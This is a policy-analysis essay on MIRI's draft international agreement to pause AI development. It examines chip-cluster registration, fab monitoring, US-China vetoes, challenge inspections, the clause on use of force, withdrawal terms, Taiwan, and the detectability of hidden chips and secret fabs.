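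A lower threshold is harder to enforce because smaller data centers are harder to find. According to the notes on *If Anyone Builds It*, data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. The drafters are unsure about those with 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They chose a threshold of 16 partly because any lower number would be even less feasible.

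### Article V: registering the chips that exist

Each member would have 120 days to find every covered cluster on its territory, move it to a declared site if necessary, and send the treaty body a register. The register would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected, and members would have to update it at least every 90 days. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only this one requires owners to consolidate their chips in monitored sites.

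Large companies could keep their big data centers in private hands and in the same place, with inspectors added. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. The authors compare this to renting cloud computing. Members should keep AI chips apart from other computers where they can. They must also keep the number of sites manageable and let inspectors in, and the text suggests that a team should be able to reach any site from an international airport within 12 hours.

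The authors' appendix on finding chips sits awkwardly with the 120-day deadline. It gives the following times for an H100 cluster of each size to finish a run, and the date by which governments should have registered clusters of that size:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
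| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Except for the largest, clusters of each size are due for registration at about the time they could finish a forbidden run. This order is sensible, but a government that took until the second year to register its smallest clusters would have been violating Article V for more than a year. Negotiators could fix this by giving clusters below 100 chips a later deadline. The paper also mentions a staged approach, with the warning that it would give states more time to hide chips.

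The schedule also doesn't account for clusters working together. Ten clusters of 100 chips that cooperated efficiently could finish a banned run in 12 days, long before day 100. Even the deadline for large clusters is realistic only if governments have prepared. The authors want governments to track clusters above 1,000 chips before the agreement takes effect, and *The Closing Window* recommends that they start identifying stockpiles at home and abroad now.

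Owners would have to announce any transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead and get the treaty body's approval. Inspectors could watch the move. If ten million chips a year left the factories in racks of 72, the body would have to approve about 380 racks a day, plus resales and trips between packaging plants, testing firms and server makers. The rule has no minimum size, so on a strict reading someone selling a single used H100 would also have to give two weeks' notice.

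Article V treats broken and surplus chips as working chips until the body certifies their destruction. This rule could help inspectors catch false yield reports, which are easier to expose if the fab keeps its rejected dies for them to count and retest. If a rejected die counts as a defective AI chip, Article V already forbids the fab from throwing it away unsupervised. But the rule may apply only to finished chips, since Article II does not specify when a piece of silicon becomes a chip.

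### Article VI: watching the factories

Under Article VI, members would monitor the plants that make HBM and logic dies, then track the chips through testing, packaging and server assembly. They would also monitor key inputs to production. The purpose is to track every new AI chip until someone installs it in a declared cluster, and to prevent an unmonitored supply chain from developing.

Articles V and VI conflict over small purchases. Under Article V, a university may keep eight H100s without declaring them, because eight is below the threshold. Article VI, however, requires monitors to track each new chip until it reaches a declared cluster, and the university does not have one. The drafters seem to have meant to allow such sales, since the notes to Article V explain that they decided against registering every loose chip. If so, new chips would keep escaping monitoring in small lots. If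 small buyers took 1 percent of an output of ten million chips a year, they would get 100,000 chips, enough to fill 6,250 clusters of 16.

The article covers factories that are "producing or potentially producing" AI chips. The word "potentially" is necessary because a fab that makes phone processors could later take an order for AI chips. It also greatly widens the duty. AI chips take only a small share of the most advanced wafers, so inspectors would spend much of their time in plants, or parts of plants, that make something else. An annex would define which facilities qualify, but the text does not specify who would decide doubtful cases.

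#### Stopping production where monitoring fails

If monitors cannot track a plant's output, the plant must stop making AI chips until the treaty body accepts its monitoring arrangements. None of the earlier proposals contains a rule like this. The manufacturer loses sales for as long as its dispute with the inspectors continues.

The rule also applies where monitoring is feasible but members have not yet set it up, and unlike Article V it has no grace period. Read strictly, it would stop every AI chip production line in the world on the first day. Scher and Thiergart estimated that fab inspections would take up to a year to introduce even with strong political support. At the rate Epoch AI expects for 2026, each month of waiting would mean about 1.9 million fewer H100-equivalents from Nvidia alone. The MIRI paper describes earlier stages in which the United States and China would track chips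 voluntarily, and the rule makes sense only if those stages include the main factories.

A halt would also need its own inspectors. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists options for chip factories, including shutting down a fab in a way that others can confirm by satellite or from its electricity use. These methods work when a whole plant shuts down. A fab that stopped making AI chips but kept making phone processors would look the same from above and use about as much power, so someone would have to check the wafers, and the plants most likely to receive a halt order are those where such checks have already failed.

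#### Selling chips and selling machines

The treaty body would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and would track them. If China joined, Nvidia could sell to Chinese companies unless the body found a reason to object. That would undo much of recent American export policy. Access to these chips is probably the most valuable part of the agreement for Beijing.

Any sale of chip-making machines needs the unanimous approval of the Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. The council has to consider whether the buyer might divert the machines or leave the agreement. The paper's reasoning is that AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can make chips for many. The main concern is a country that joins, builds a supply chain with foreign machines, and then withdraws.

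The rule applies to sales inside a country as well as between countries. An American toolmaker would need Beijing's consent to equip a Micron HBM plant in the United States, and a Chinese toolmaker would need Washington's to supply SMIC. Either government could therefore stop the other from expanding its AI chip industry.

How much the rule would limit output depends on the machines a fab already has. Lithography machines that print phone processors can also print AI chips, so a country could increase its AI chip production several times over by switching those machines over. It would then run short of packaging and HBM. The rule would have more effect there, because the machines used for them have fewer other uses.

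The agreement also has a loophole because the same machines can make phone chips and AI chips, and it does not restrict trade between members in machines for advanced chips that are not AI chips. If the annex classified machines by their intended use, SMIC could order more of the ordinary lithography machines it already uses for Huawei's AI chips, say they were for phone chips, and avoid the council. If the annex classified machines by what they can do, the United States and China would each gain a veto over most of the world's advanced fab equipment, including equipment for plants that have never made an AI chip. Classifying machines by what they can do would protect the agreement better, but other countries would find it much harder to accept.

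Countries that do not join would normally get neither AI chips nor the machines to make them. MIRI argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, fabs and cloud access could restrain these countries. Article VI does not stop non-members from renting chips in member countries, where monitors could see how the chips were used. The notes mention a ban on such rentals as a possible extra step. Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless list restrictions on cloud access among the draft's measures.

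#### The optional production limit

The council may also limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year. The text sets no number and leaves open whether to count chips or computing power. The limit should allow for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications", while preventing a stockpile that would help a country race ahead after leaving the agreement.

A limit based on replacement needs would almost close the AI chip industry in the first year and let it return to its present size by the fourth, because most of the world's AI chips are so new. If each chip lasts four years and sales of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year, about 4 percent of the computing power that exists at the end of 2026 would wear out in 2027. That is 1.5 million of 38 million H100-equivalents, compared with the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026. By 2030, when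 the chips sold in 2026 wear out, the world would need about 23 million replacements. Negotiators who wanted a steady limit would need another formula.

MIRI's limit has a narrower purpose than the quotas of Al Ramiah and colleagues. It is meant only to prevent breakout, and the council might never use it.

### Can inspectors recognize an AI chip?

The MIRI draft gives different answers about how easily AI chips can be told apart from other chips. According to the notes to Article VI, AI chips and other chips made with the same processes "are easily differentiated", based on features such as HBM and matrix circuits. But according to the notes to Article II, "there isn't a bright line" between AI chips and others. The discussion of precedents for Article VI describes monitoring chip production as complicated because it is difficult to tell from the outside what a chip can do. Scher had also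 written with Thiergart that AI chips are "not particularly physically distinct", in a passage about how easily a state could hide small clusters.

These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Scher and Thiergart were thinking of a searcher who has to notice a few thousand chips somewhere in a large country. An engineer inside a fab has a much easier job, since the layout of an H100 looks nothing like that of a phone processor. Products in between are harder to classify. A powerful gaming card has matrix circuits but no HBM, and Huawei's AI chips with slower memory would fail the HBM test even though they are obviously made for AI.

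Article V can work despite this uncertainty because its cluster rule is designed to avoid defining an AI chip. An inspector in a data center adds up the capacity of all the chips that could run AI, and if the total is above the threshold, the cluster falls under the rules. Article VI requires a definition because inspectors in a fab have to decide, for each product, whether to count the wafers, follow the dies and apply a production limit.

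The annex could use a numerical test, covering any chip above a certain TPP or with more than a certain amount of memory of any type. A low threshold would cover gaming cards, and every shipment of them would require two weeks' notice. A high threshold would encourage manufacturers to design chips just below it and sell more of them, as Nvidia did when it made slower chips for China to comply with American export rules.

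The annexes would also have to specify how monitors work inside a factory, because Article VI does not. That is probably why Koopmanschap and Barten credit the draft with production tracking and caps but not with fab inspections. MIRI defends the omission by pointing to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the IAEA. The comparison is fair for inspection methods but weaker for definitions, because the IAEA's 1956 statute already specified which types of uranium and plutonium counted as special fissionable material. Governments that signed MIRI's current text would not know which of their factories they had opened to inspection.

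### Why the authors did not ban production

As a fallback, the authors write, members could ban all production of new AI chips if monitoring and efforts to stop smuggling both proved infeasible. A ban would reduce the number of chips that could be diverted, but also the number available for permitted work, such as running existing models.

Under a ban, inspectors would not need a wafer balance, because a single AI wafer would prove a violation. A random check of 300 wafers would probably catch a fab that secretly used 1 percent of its wafers for AI chips. But inspectors would still need to enter every advanced fab and know what counts as an AI chip.

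The MIRI team also considered shutting down existing chips together with the factories. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to respond. With today's chips left in place, breakout could be quick. The team accepts this risk because they believe monitoring would be enough if governments were willing to enforce the rules, and because they think a less costly agreement is more likely to be adopted.

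That judgment is reasonable as long as the monitoring works. A ban on new chips alone would do little in the early years, because the existing stock would still be large. It would also remove the main reward for joining, which is being able to buy new chips.

### Changes from the earlier version

The authors' text grew out of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website *If Anyone Builds It*. Most of the wording on chips is the same, including the 16-chip line, the 120-day deadline and the rule that stops production where monitoring fails. The main differences are these:

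| | Earlier version | MIRI agreement, as amended in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity | The same, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory |
| Moving chips | 14 days' notice, and the agency must have a chance to observe | 14 days' notice, and the treaty body must approve |
| Selling chip-making machines to a member | Approval depends on the risk of diversion or withdrawal | The same assessment, with unanimous approval by the council |
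| Annual production limit | None | Optional |
| Monitoring of factories | The agency carries it out | The treaty body coordinates it |

The earlier version would create a world agency with a 15-member council that decides most questions by majority. MIRI's draft would instead create a coalition in which the United States and China must agree. On paper, this makes the rules on machines for chip factories much stricter, because a majority of the council could have approved a sale over the objection of one great power. It also makes the production limit harder to adopt.

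The earlier notes to Article VI, on *If Anyone Builds It*, do not mention Chinese factories. The later notes add that China has its own emerging supply chain, which produces some notable AI chips, but they still describe monitoring as quite feasible. The text of Article VI was not changed to address Chinese factories specifically. It includes HBM plants among the sites to monitor, but many of Huawei's chips probably use other memory, so monitors in China would have to rely mostly on counts at SMIC's fabs and at packaging plants.

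## The MIRI draft agreement: decisions, inspections and penalties

Article VI leaves much to annexes that have not been written, so its effect on a chip factory would depend on who writes them. MIRI's Article III gives most of that power to the United States and China. They are the only founding members of the Executive Council, which takes every positive decision by consensus, and each can veto any decision of the treaty body.

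### Two governments with vetoes

The Council would appoint a Director-General to run the treaty body for four years, and could recall that person. The body's division for chip tracking and manufacturing safeguards would deal with the factories. Member states would do much of the monitoring themselves under the body's protocols, so an inspector at a South Korean memory plant might well be an official of another government. The United States and China would also each run a separate verification effort with their own intelligence agencies, and the body would have to give both countries all the information it receives, unfiltered.

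The MIRI draft's arrangement is closer to a Cold War treaty between two powers than to a world agency. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 33 arms-control treaties. Two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time, while treaties with many members used an organization's inspectors almost half the time. The paper recommends a new AI organization with its own inspectors, partly because governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

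The veto matters most under the rule that stops AI chip production wherever monitors cannot track it. If the treaty body decided that it could not track production at a Chinese fab, China could veto the decision and the fab would keep running. If the body approved new monitoring at a Taiwanese line that had stopped, China could veto the approval and the line would stay shut. The United States could do the same to a Chinese line. Read strictly, the rule would stop every line on the first day, so each would need an approval that either government could block. Negotiators could remove most of this leverage by letting an approval stand unless both governments objected.

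The Director-General can act alone only in emergencies, and can then change, for 30 days, the training thresholds, the size of a covered cluster or the limits on research. This power does not extend to Article VI. If a manufacturer designed a chip just outside the definition of an AI chip, the body could not change the definition without the consent of both governments.

Countries that host much of the chip supply chain would have little formal say. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could attend Council debates if the two founders invited them, but the founders could amend the agreement without their votes. MIRI argues that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI, that a small Council can respond faster, and that the Council can admit more members. However, each new member would have a veto under a consensus rule.

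### Complaints and challenge inspections

If American intelligence officers believed that a building near Shanghai was packaging logic dies that SMIC had reported as rejects, the United States could send China a formal complaint under Article XI. China would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days. The United States could then take the matter to the Council, which has no deadline for ruling. Five days is quick for a factory, since packaging happens about eight weeks before a chip ships, but slow for a hidden data center, where 10,000 H100s could exceed the compute threshold for banned training in 28 hours.

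The United States could also request a challenge inspection immediately. If the Council agreed, China would have to open the building within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another member could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, which would be useful because a month's hidden dies would fit in a small van. But the Council would probably not agree, because China has one of its two votes. Either founder could block any inspection on its own soil or in a friendly third country.

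By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, which MIRI cites as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. According to *Executive Council*, a page from OPCW, the organization that runs the treaty, the council has 41 members and needs a three-quarter majority to stop an inspection. That is 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

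| | MIRI draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a complaint | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain | 10 days |
| If the council does nothing | No inspection | The inspection goes ahead |
| Vote of the accused state | Counts, if it sits on the Council | Does not count |
| Choice of inspectors | Accuser and accused must both approve them | The Director-General chooses |
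| Yearly limit | 20 in each member's territory | None |

The draft would give inspectors faster access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can reach the country 12 hours after the accused government learns of the request, but that government may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. MIRI's 24-hour limit would leave much less time to clear a building, if the inspection went ahead. The notes call challenge inspections a critical function but don't explain why the draft shifts the burden of the vote.

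A better voting rule would not guarantee inspections either. No member of the chemical weapons treaty requested one in its first 25 years, although OPCW (2025) records that members had asked the organization's staff to improve their readiness. In 2018 the United States and its allies fired missiles at Syrian chemical weapons sites instead of requesting an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites the arms-control expert Paul Walker, who asked why the United States had not tried an inspection if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them.

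Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use challenge inspections against a suspect backed by a great power. They propose automatic triggers, so that no government has to make the accusation. For a fab, the trigger could be a wafer balance that stayed outside the agreed tolerance for several months. Alternatively, the accused state could be excluded from the vote on an inspection. In a Council of two, that would leave the decision to its rival, so each power could inspect the other on demand up to the yearly limit. The 1987 missile treaty worked much like this, at first allowing each side 20 short-notice inspections a year without a vote.

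A quota of 20 challenge inspections may be too small for a search. MIRI's appendix suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a data center, and China has far more than 20 smelters. If those visits counted as challenge inspections, they would use up the quota before inspectors visited a suspected packaging plant.

Employees may be a better source on hidden output, since only a few people in a testing department would need to know about a false yield report. Article X forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, cancels secrecy contracts that would silence them, and requires members to offer them asylum. It also requires the treaty body to protect their identities, but a later paragraph forbids the body to withhold any information from the United States or China. The agreement should specify which paragraph prevails, because a Chinese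 engineer who reported SMIC would need to know.

### Penalties, sabotage and military action

If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict a country's AI activities, make it give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. These penalties would work against most members but not against the two founders, because a finding needs consensus and neither founder is likely to vote to find itself in violation.

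Article XII also lets any member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying, or is about to try, to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware or on facilities that directly support AI development. Except in emergencies, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It does not need the Executive Council's permission to act, although inspecting a suspect factory would require Chinese and American consent.

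The article requires an attacker to keep its use of force proportionate, reduce civilian harm where practical, publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and stop once the threat has gone. The attacker may not use the action as a pretext for annexation or regime change. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but here too a founder could block a finding against itself.

A factory violation alone would probably not justify force. The agreement presumes that unauthorized AI development above the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, but it doesn't presume the same about unreported chips. A government that attacked a fab for falsifying its yields would need other evidence of what the chips were for. It would also struggle to show that the attack was proportionate, because advanced fabs spend most of their capacity on phones, PCs and other products. Disabling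 a dedicated AI packaging line would do much less damage.

### Whether the force clause is lawful

MIRI bases the clause on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a danger that may develop later. Training a model is also not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The drafters' best argument is that a superintelligence might leave no later chance to respond. That argument is strongest for a data center close to finishing a forbidden training run and weak for a fab, whose chips would not reach a data center for months.

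Members could argue that signing the agreement counted as consent to such actions, but lawyers would dispute whether consent to force given years earlier is still valid. Countries that never joined have not consented, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The clearest lawful route is a Security Council resolution authorizing force, which Russia, Britain or France could veto even if the United States and China agreed.

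The precedents MIRI lists include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. They show that governments carry out such attacks, but not that the law allows them. The list leaves out Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which the UN Security Council unanimously condemned as a violation of the UN Charter. That attack is closer than most to a strike on a chip factory, because Israel destroyed the reactor for what it might later produce.

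### Whether it would deter or provoke

Most arms-control treaties leave the threat of force unstated. MIRI argues in its notes that stating it would make the consequences clear to potential violators and let the text set limits on force. MIRI adds in its May 2026 summary that governments that understood the danger might attack even without a treaty, so a treaty that gave them inspections and a way to settle disputes could prevent a war.

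MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), however, argues that deterrence may fail because some powerful actors may want superintelligence too much for any threat to stop them, and that a coalition would have to defeat their efforts, as the Allies defeated the Axis powers. A government that expected to be one of those actors would have a reason to hide its factories early.

The clause would probably affect small states most, but they are also the easiest to stop without it. Fabs outside China depend on foreign machines, spare parts and service, so a coalition could close one by cutting off supplies. Threatening to bomb a fab in China or the United States would risk war with a nuclear power. Under Article XII, members promise not to retaliate against a justified action, but a government that had already broken the agreement would be unlikely to keep that promise.

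Force can also lead a country to pursue its program in secret. After the Osirak attack, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret bomb program. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, presented strikes on infrastructure as a last resort and said nobody yet knew how effective the attacks on Iran had been.

### Leaving the agreement

A member may withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but it must give 12 months' notice, twice as long as in Miotti's treaty. During that year it must either send its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place the Council approves or make them permanently unusable. After withdrawing, it can still face Protective Actions if it tries to develop superintelligence.

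This requirement would affect much more than AI. Advanced chips include everything made at 28 nanometers or finer, so a country that left would lose the machines that make its phone processors and many of its car chips. South Korea or Taiwan would give up one of its most important industries. The threat of that loss is a strong reason not to leave, but it might also lead a government to refuse to join.

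The withdrawal terms would be hard to enforce against a founding member. If China gave notice, it would still have a vote on where its machines went, and a country that was leaving in order to race would have little reason to destroy them. MIRI acknowledges this difficulty, citing North Korea, which kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. In its notes, MIRI suggests stronger options: kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licenses, or moving key infrastructure to third countries that could confiscate it. Negotiators could put similar locks on lithography machines, though China would have to accept them on machines built by its own companies.

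### Taiwan

Taiwan could not easily sign the agreement, so MIRI proposes an arrangement like the one for its nuclear reactors. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the agency. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about chips and accept routine and challenge inspections at its fabs.

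That arrangement would settle who may enter the building, but several problems in the text would remain. Article I allows only members to produce AI chips, and Article VI normally bars non-members from buying AI chips and the machines that make them. Unless the arrangement treated Taiwan as a member for these purposes, TSMC would have to stop making AI chips and could not buy new ASML machines to make them.

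China's role is a more serious difference from the nuclear arrangement, to which China is not a party. Under MIRI's draft, China would receive whatever TSMC reported to the treaty body, and it could veto TSMC's machine purchases and block the restart of a stopped line. Article XII would also let China claim treaty authority for a cyberattack or military strike on a Taiwanese fab if it said it had credible evidence of a violation. The ban on annexation would still apply, but the United States would have promised not to treat a justified action as a provocation, and China could veto a finding that its action was unjustified. Before Taiwan could reasonably agree, it would need a written exemption from unilateral force, and probably a rule that only the treaty body's staff could see TSMC's records.

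### Secret projects and countries that stay out

A common objection is that China, or any other member, would sign and then cheat. The drafters' team replies that governments that truly feared superintelligence would accept intrusive checks, and would demand more if the existing ones did not convince them. At chip plants, inspectors could install cameras, count components at each stage and confirm that defective parts had been destroyed. The team expects these checks to catch nearly all new chips and most old ones. One team member guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape, and that the number would fall as chips wore out.

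Even at the low end of that guess, a single owner of all the missing chips could pass the threshold for the training ban in little more than a day. The reply therefore depends on the chips being scattered among many owners, or on someone noticing when a government gathers them. In a 2025 talk, Scher acknowledged that Washington and Beijing might each set some chips aside for a secret project once they knew that monitors were coming. Scher also expected small data centers to be hard to verify.

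The team argues that countries that never joined could do little once their old chips wore out, because members would sell them no new ones. Members would get access to shared computing power, and poorer members would get help with the cost of monitoring. Countries outside the agreement would face import bans on their AI services and, if necessary, sanctions. When a reader asked about drug cartels, a team member compared the problem to keeping weapons materials from terrorists. The team member said that governments would crack down on smuggling and that few people have the skills to build a frontier model.

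The reply is convincing for nearly all countries, because they depend on imported chips. The team concedes that a pause cannot remove the risk entirely without worldwide membership. The plan also assumes that the United States and China have already joined. Without China, the coalition would have no inspectors at SMIC, and Huawei could keep building chips with Chinese machines and memory. The coalition would lack the main chip designers and the largest buyers if the United States stayed out.

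On the forum LessWrong, eva b describes a proposal for that case. Middle powers would first form a coalition, then use trade restrictions to press the superpowers and other holdouts into a verification system like the one in MIRI's Articles IV to IX. The countries that make the EUV machines and most of the HBM would give the coalition real leverage over American chip designers, but less over China, which already has to do without EUV machines.

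## Whether production monitoring still works when less computing power is enough

Every limit in these drafts is based on the assumption that training a dangerous model takes a certain amount of computing power, and that amount keeps falling as researchers find better methods. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett, one of the drafters of the MIRI agreement, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A developer could match Grok 4 with a tenth of its training computing power after about two years at the slow rate, or seven months at the fast rate.

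A treaty body can lower its limits as the computing power needed falls, as MIRI's draft allows and Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend. Its inspectors would then have to catch smaller violations, which need fewer chips and smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten study how far a limit can fall before enforcement stops working.

### Where enforcement breaks down

They start from the principle that any set of chips large enough to break an agreement must be monitored. A treaty body must therefore keep monitored data centers from doing forbidden work, bring every new chip into a monitored data center, and find undeclared chips. For each task, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the limit, in FLOP or a similar unit, below which a measure no longer works.

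Declared data centers are the easiest case. Inspectors check each chip individually, so a lower limit means more sites and higher costs but doesn't make any check less reliable. If cameras, sensors and repeated training runs still leave doubts, the operator can cut the power to the whole building while inspectors watch.

For new chips, Koopmanschap and Barten combine tracking from the fab to the data center with a ban on transfers outside the monitored channel and a halt at any fab that monitors cannot track. They expect the tracking and the transfer ban to work at any limit, because both rely on a supply chain with very few firms. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), whose recommendations do not represent the organization's official views, also argues that this concentration means fewer players have to agree to a verification system. Koopmanschap and Barten concede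 that chips lost in transit matter more when a violation requires fewer of them, but they find no cluster size at which tracking stops working.

That is true of the method, but the accuracy it needs changes greatly. The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach the limit in each training ban within a year, at Shavit's speed, and what share of a yearly output of ten million chips they would be.

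| Training ban above | H100s needed for one year | Power they would draw | Share of yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 31,700 | 32 megawatts | 0.3 percent |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,170 | 3 megawatts | 0.03 percent |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 317 | 0.3 megawatts | 0.003 percent |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 0.03 megawatts | 0.0003 percent |

If monitors lost track of one chip in a thousand, 10,000 chips a year would go missing. Under a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, the level in *A Narrow Path*, a year's missing chips would not be enough to finish one forbidden training run in the following year. Under MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, they would be enough to finish more than 300. Tracking therefore becomes less effective gradually as the limit falls, and each tenfold cut in the limit requires a tenfold cut in losses to give the same protection.

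The finding that monitoring and tracking still work is also partly an assumption, because Koopmanschap and Barten treat measures taken largely from MIRI's draft as technically sufficient and then examine how a falling limit affects them. They don't consider legal or commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Raymond Koopmanschap, one of them, also has a stake in the comparison because he is the second author of the Compute Pause Button paper, one of the eight proposals they assess. There is no sign that this helped the paper, which they credit with no measures for finding hidden chips, the task they consider decisive.

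### The chips that companies have already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail first. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and they expect more work would leave only about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in, and Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only 15 percent of the chips.

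Satellite images help find the largest sites. A 10-megawatt site, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, occupies perhaps 2,000 square meters. Its cooling towers look out of place on a building that small, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. The cooling equipment at a 1-megawatt site does not stand out.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test by the researcher Joshua Clymer. His classifier found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore provides little evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

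Even read generously, Clymer's test leaves a large gap when compared with the training bans in the table. Satellite images would probably show a site that took a year to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but they would not show one that took a year to reach 10²⁵.

Visiting every candidate site would not solve the problem either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At the IAEA's pace of 2,900 inspections a year, inspectors could visit all the larger ones within six months, but the rest would take three to ten years. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that a government had deliberately hidden, although one near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

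If factory monitoring works, no new chips could reach hidden sites, so the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once. The strongest reason to monitor production even if the search goes badly is that the hidden stock could not grow after the treaty begins.

The size of that stock is a matter of judgment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in July 2026 in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in giant data centers that are hard to hide and customer records would help trace the rest. The remaining 1.5 percent of 38 million H100-equivalents would be 570,000. A comment under the group's *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent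 of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before a deal. The group adds that its members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

Smuggling is a reason to doubt the lower figures. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 3 percent of the world's computing power at the time, roughly as much as the American AI company xAI had. The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because investigators may have noticed anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of the smuggling. Beijing could find and declare many of these chips if it wanted to, but nobody could find them from customer records alone.

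A hidden stock shrinks as chips fail, but better methods can more than make up for the loss. If half the hidden chips failed in four years while the computing power needed for a given ability fell 3-fold a year, methods would be 81 times as efficient, and the surviving chips could do what about 40 times the original stock could do today.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It calculates that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. But its scenario also restricts research on algorithms, so the result might not hold under a treaty that only counted chips.

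### Could a state build a secret fab?

The halt on untracked fabs protects a treaty only if monitors know where the fabs are. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fab for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and probably will be for some years. They cite no evidence for this, but other sources are relevant to the question.

Most of the support comes from China's difficulties with EUV lithography. In October 2026 the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex presented a prototype EUV light source. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. A light source is only one component of a lithography machine. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One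 of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalls excitement over an older type of Chinese lithography machine a few years ago but has yet to hear of a factory using it in mass production.

This evidence covers only part of the problem, because SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines rather than EUV ones. China has started to make its own DUV machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes a program moving towards limited commercial use. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. McGuire (2025) likewise testified to a US House committee that China trails the leaders in both advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

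Five machines a year will not supply much of an industry, but they are harder for outsiders to count. Baker's 2023 inspection plan uses suppliers' sales records to look for secret fabs. ASML's records are in the Netherlands, but the government being inspected would control a Chinese toolmaker's records.

China has also kept large chip projects quiet for a time. OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project'* summarizes a Reuters investigation into a prototype EUV machine that former ASML engineers built in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. They completed it in early 2025, and it fills nearly a whole factory floor. Data Center Dynamics' *Huawei accused of building secret supply network for chips* reports that in 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, alleged that Huawei had acquired at least two fabs and was building at least three more in secret.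 SemiAnalysis describes Huawei's fab network as a state-backed, rapidly expanding operation that evades American export controls.

The same year, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made. According to the Washington think tank CSIS, American national security officials normally take no interest in phone launches, but they did in this one because export controls were supposed to have cut Huawei off from the technology.

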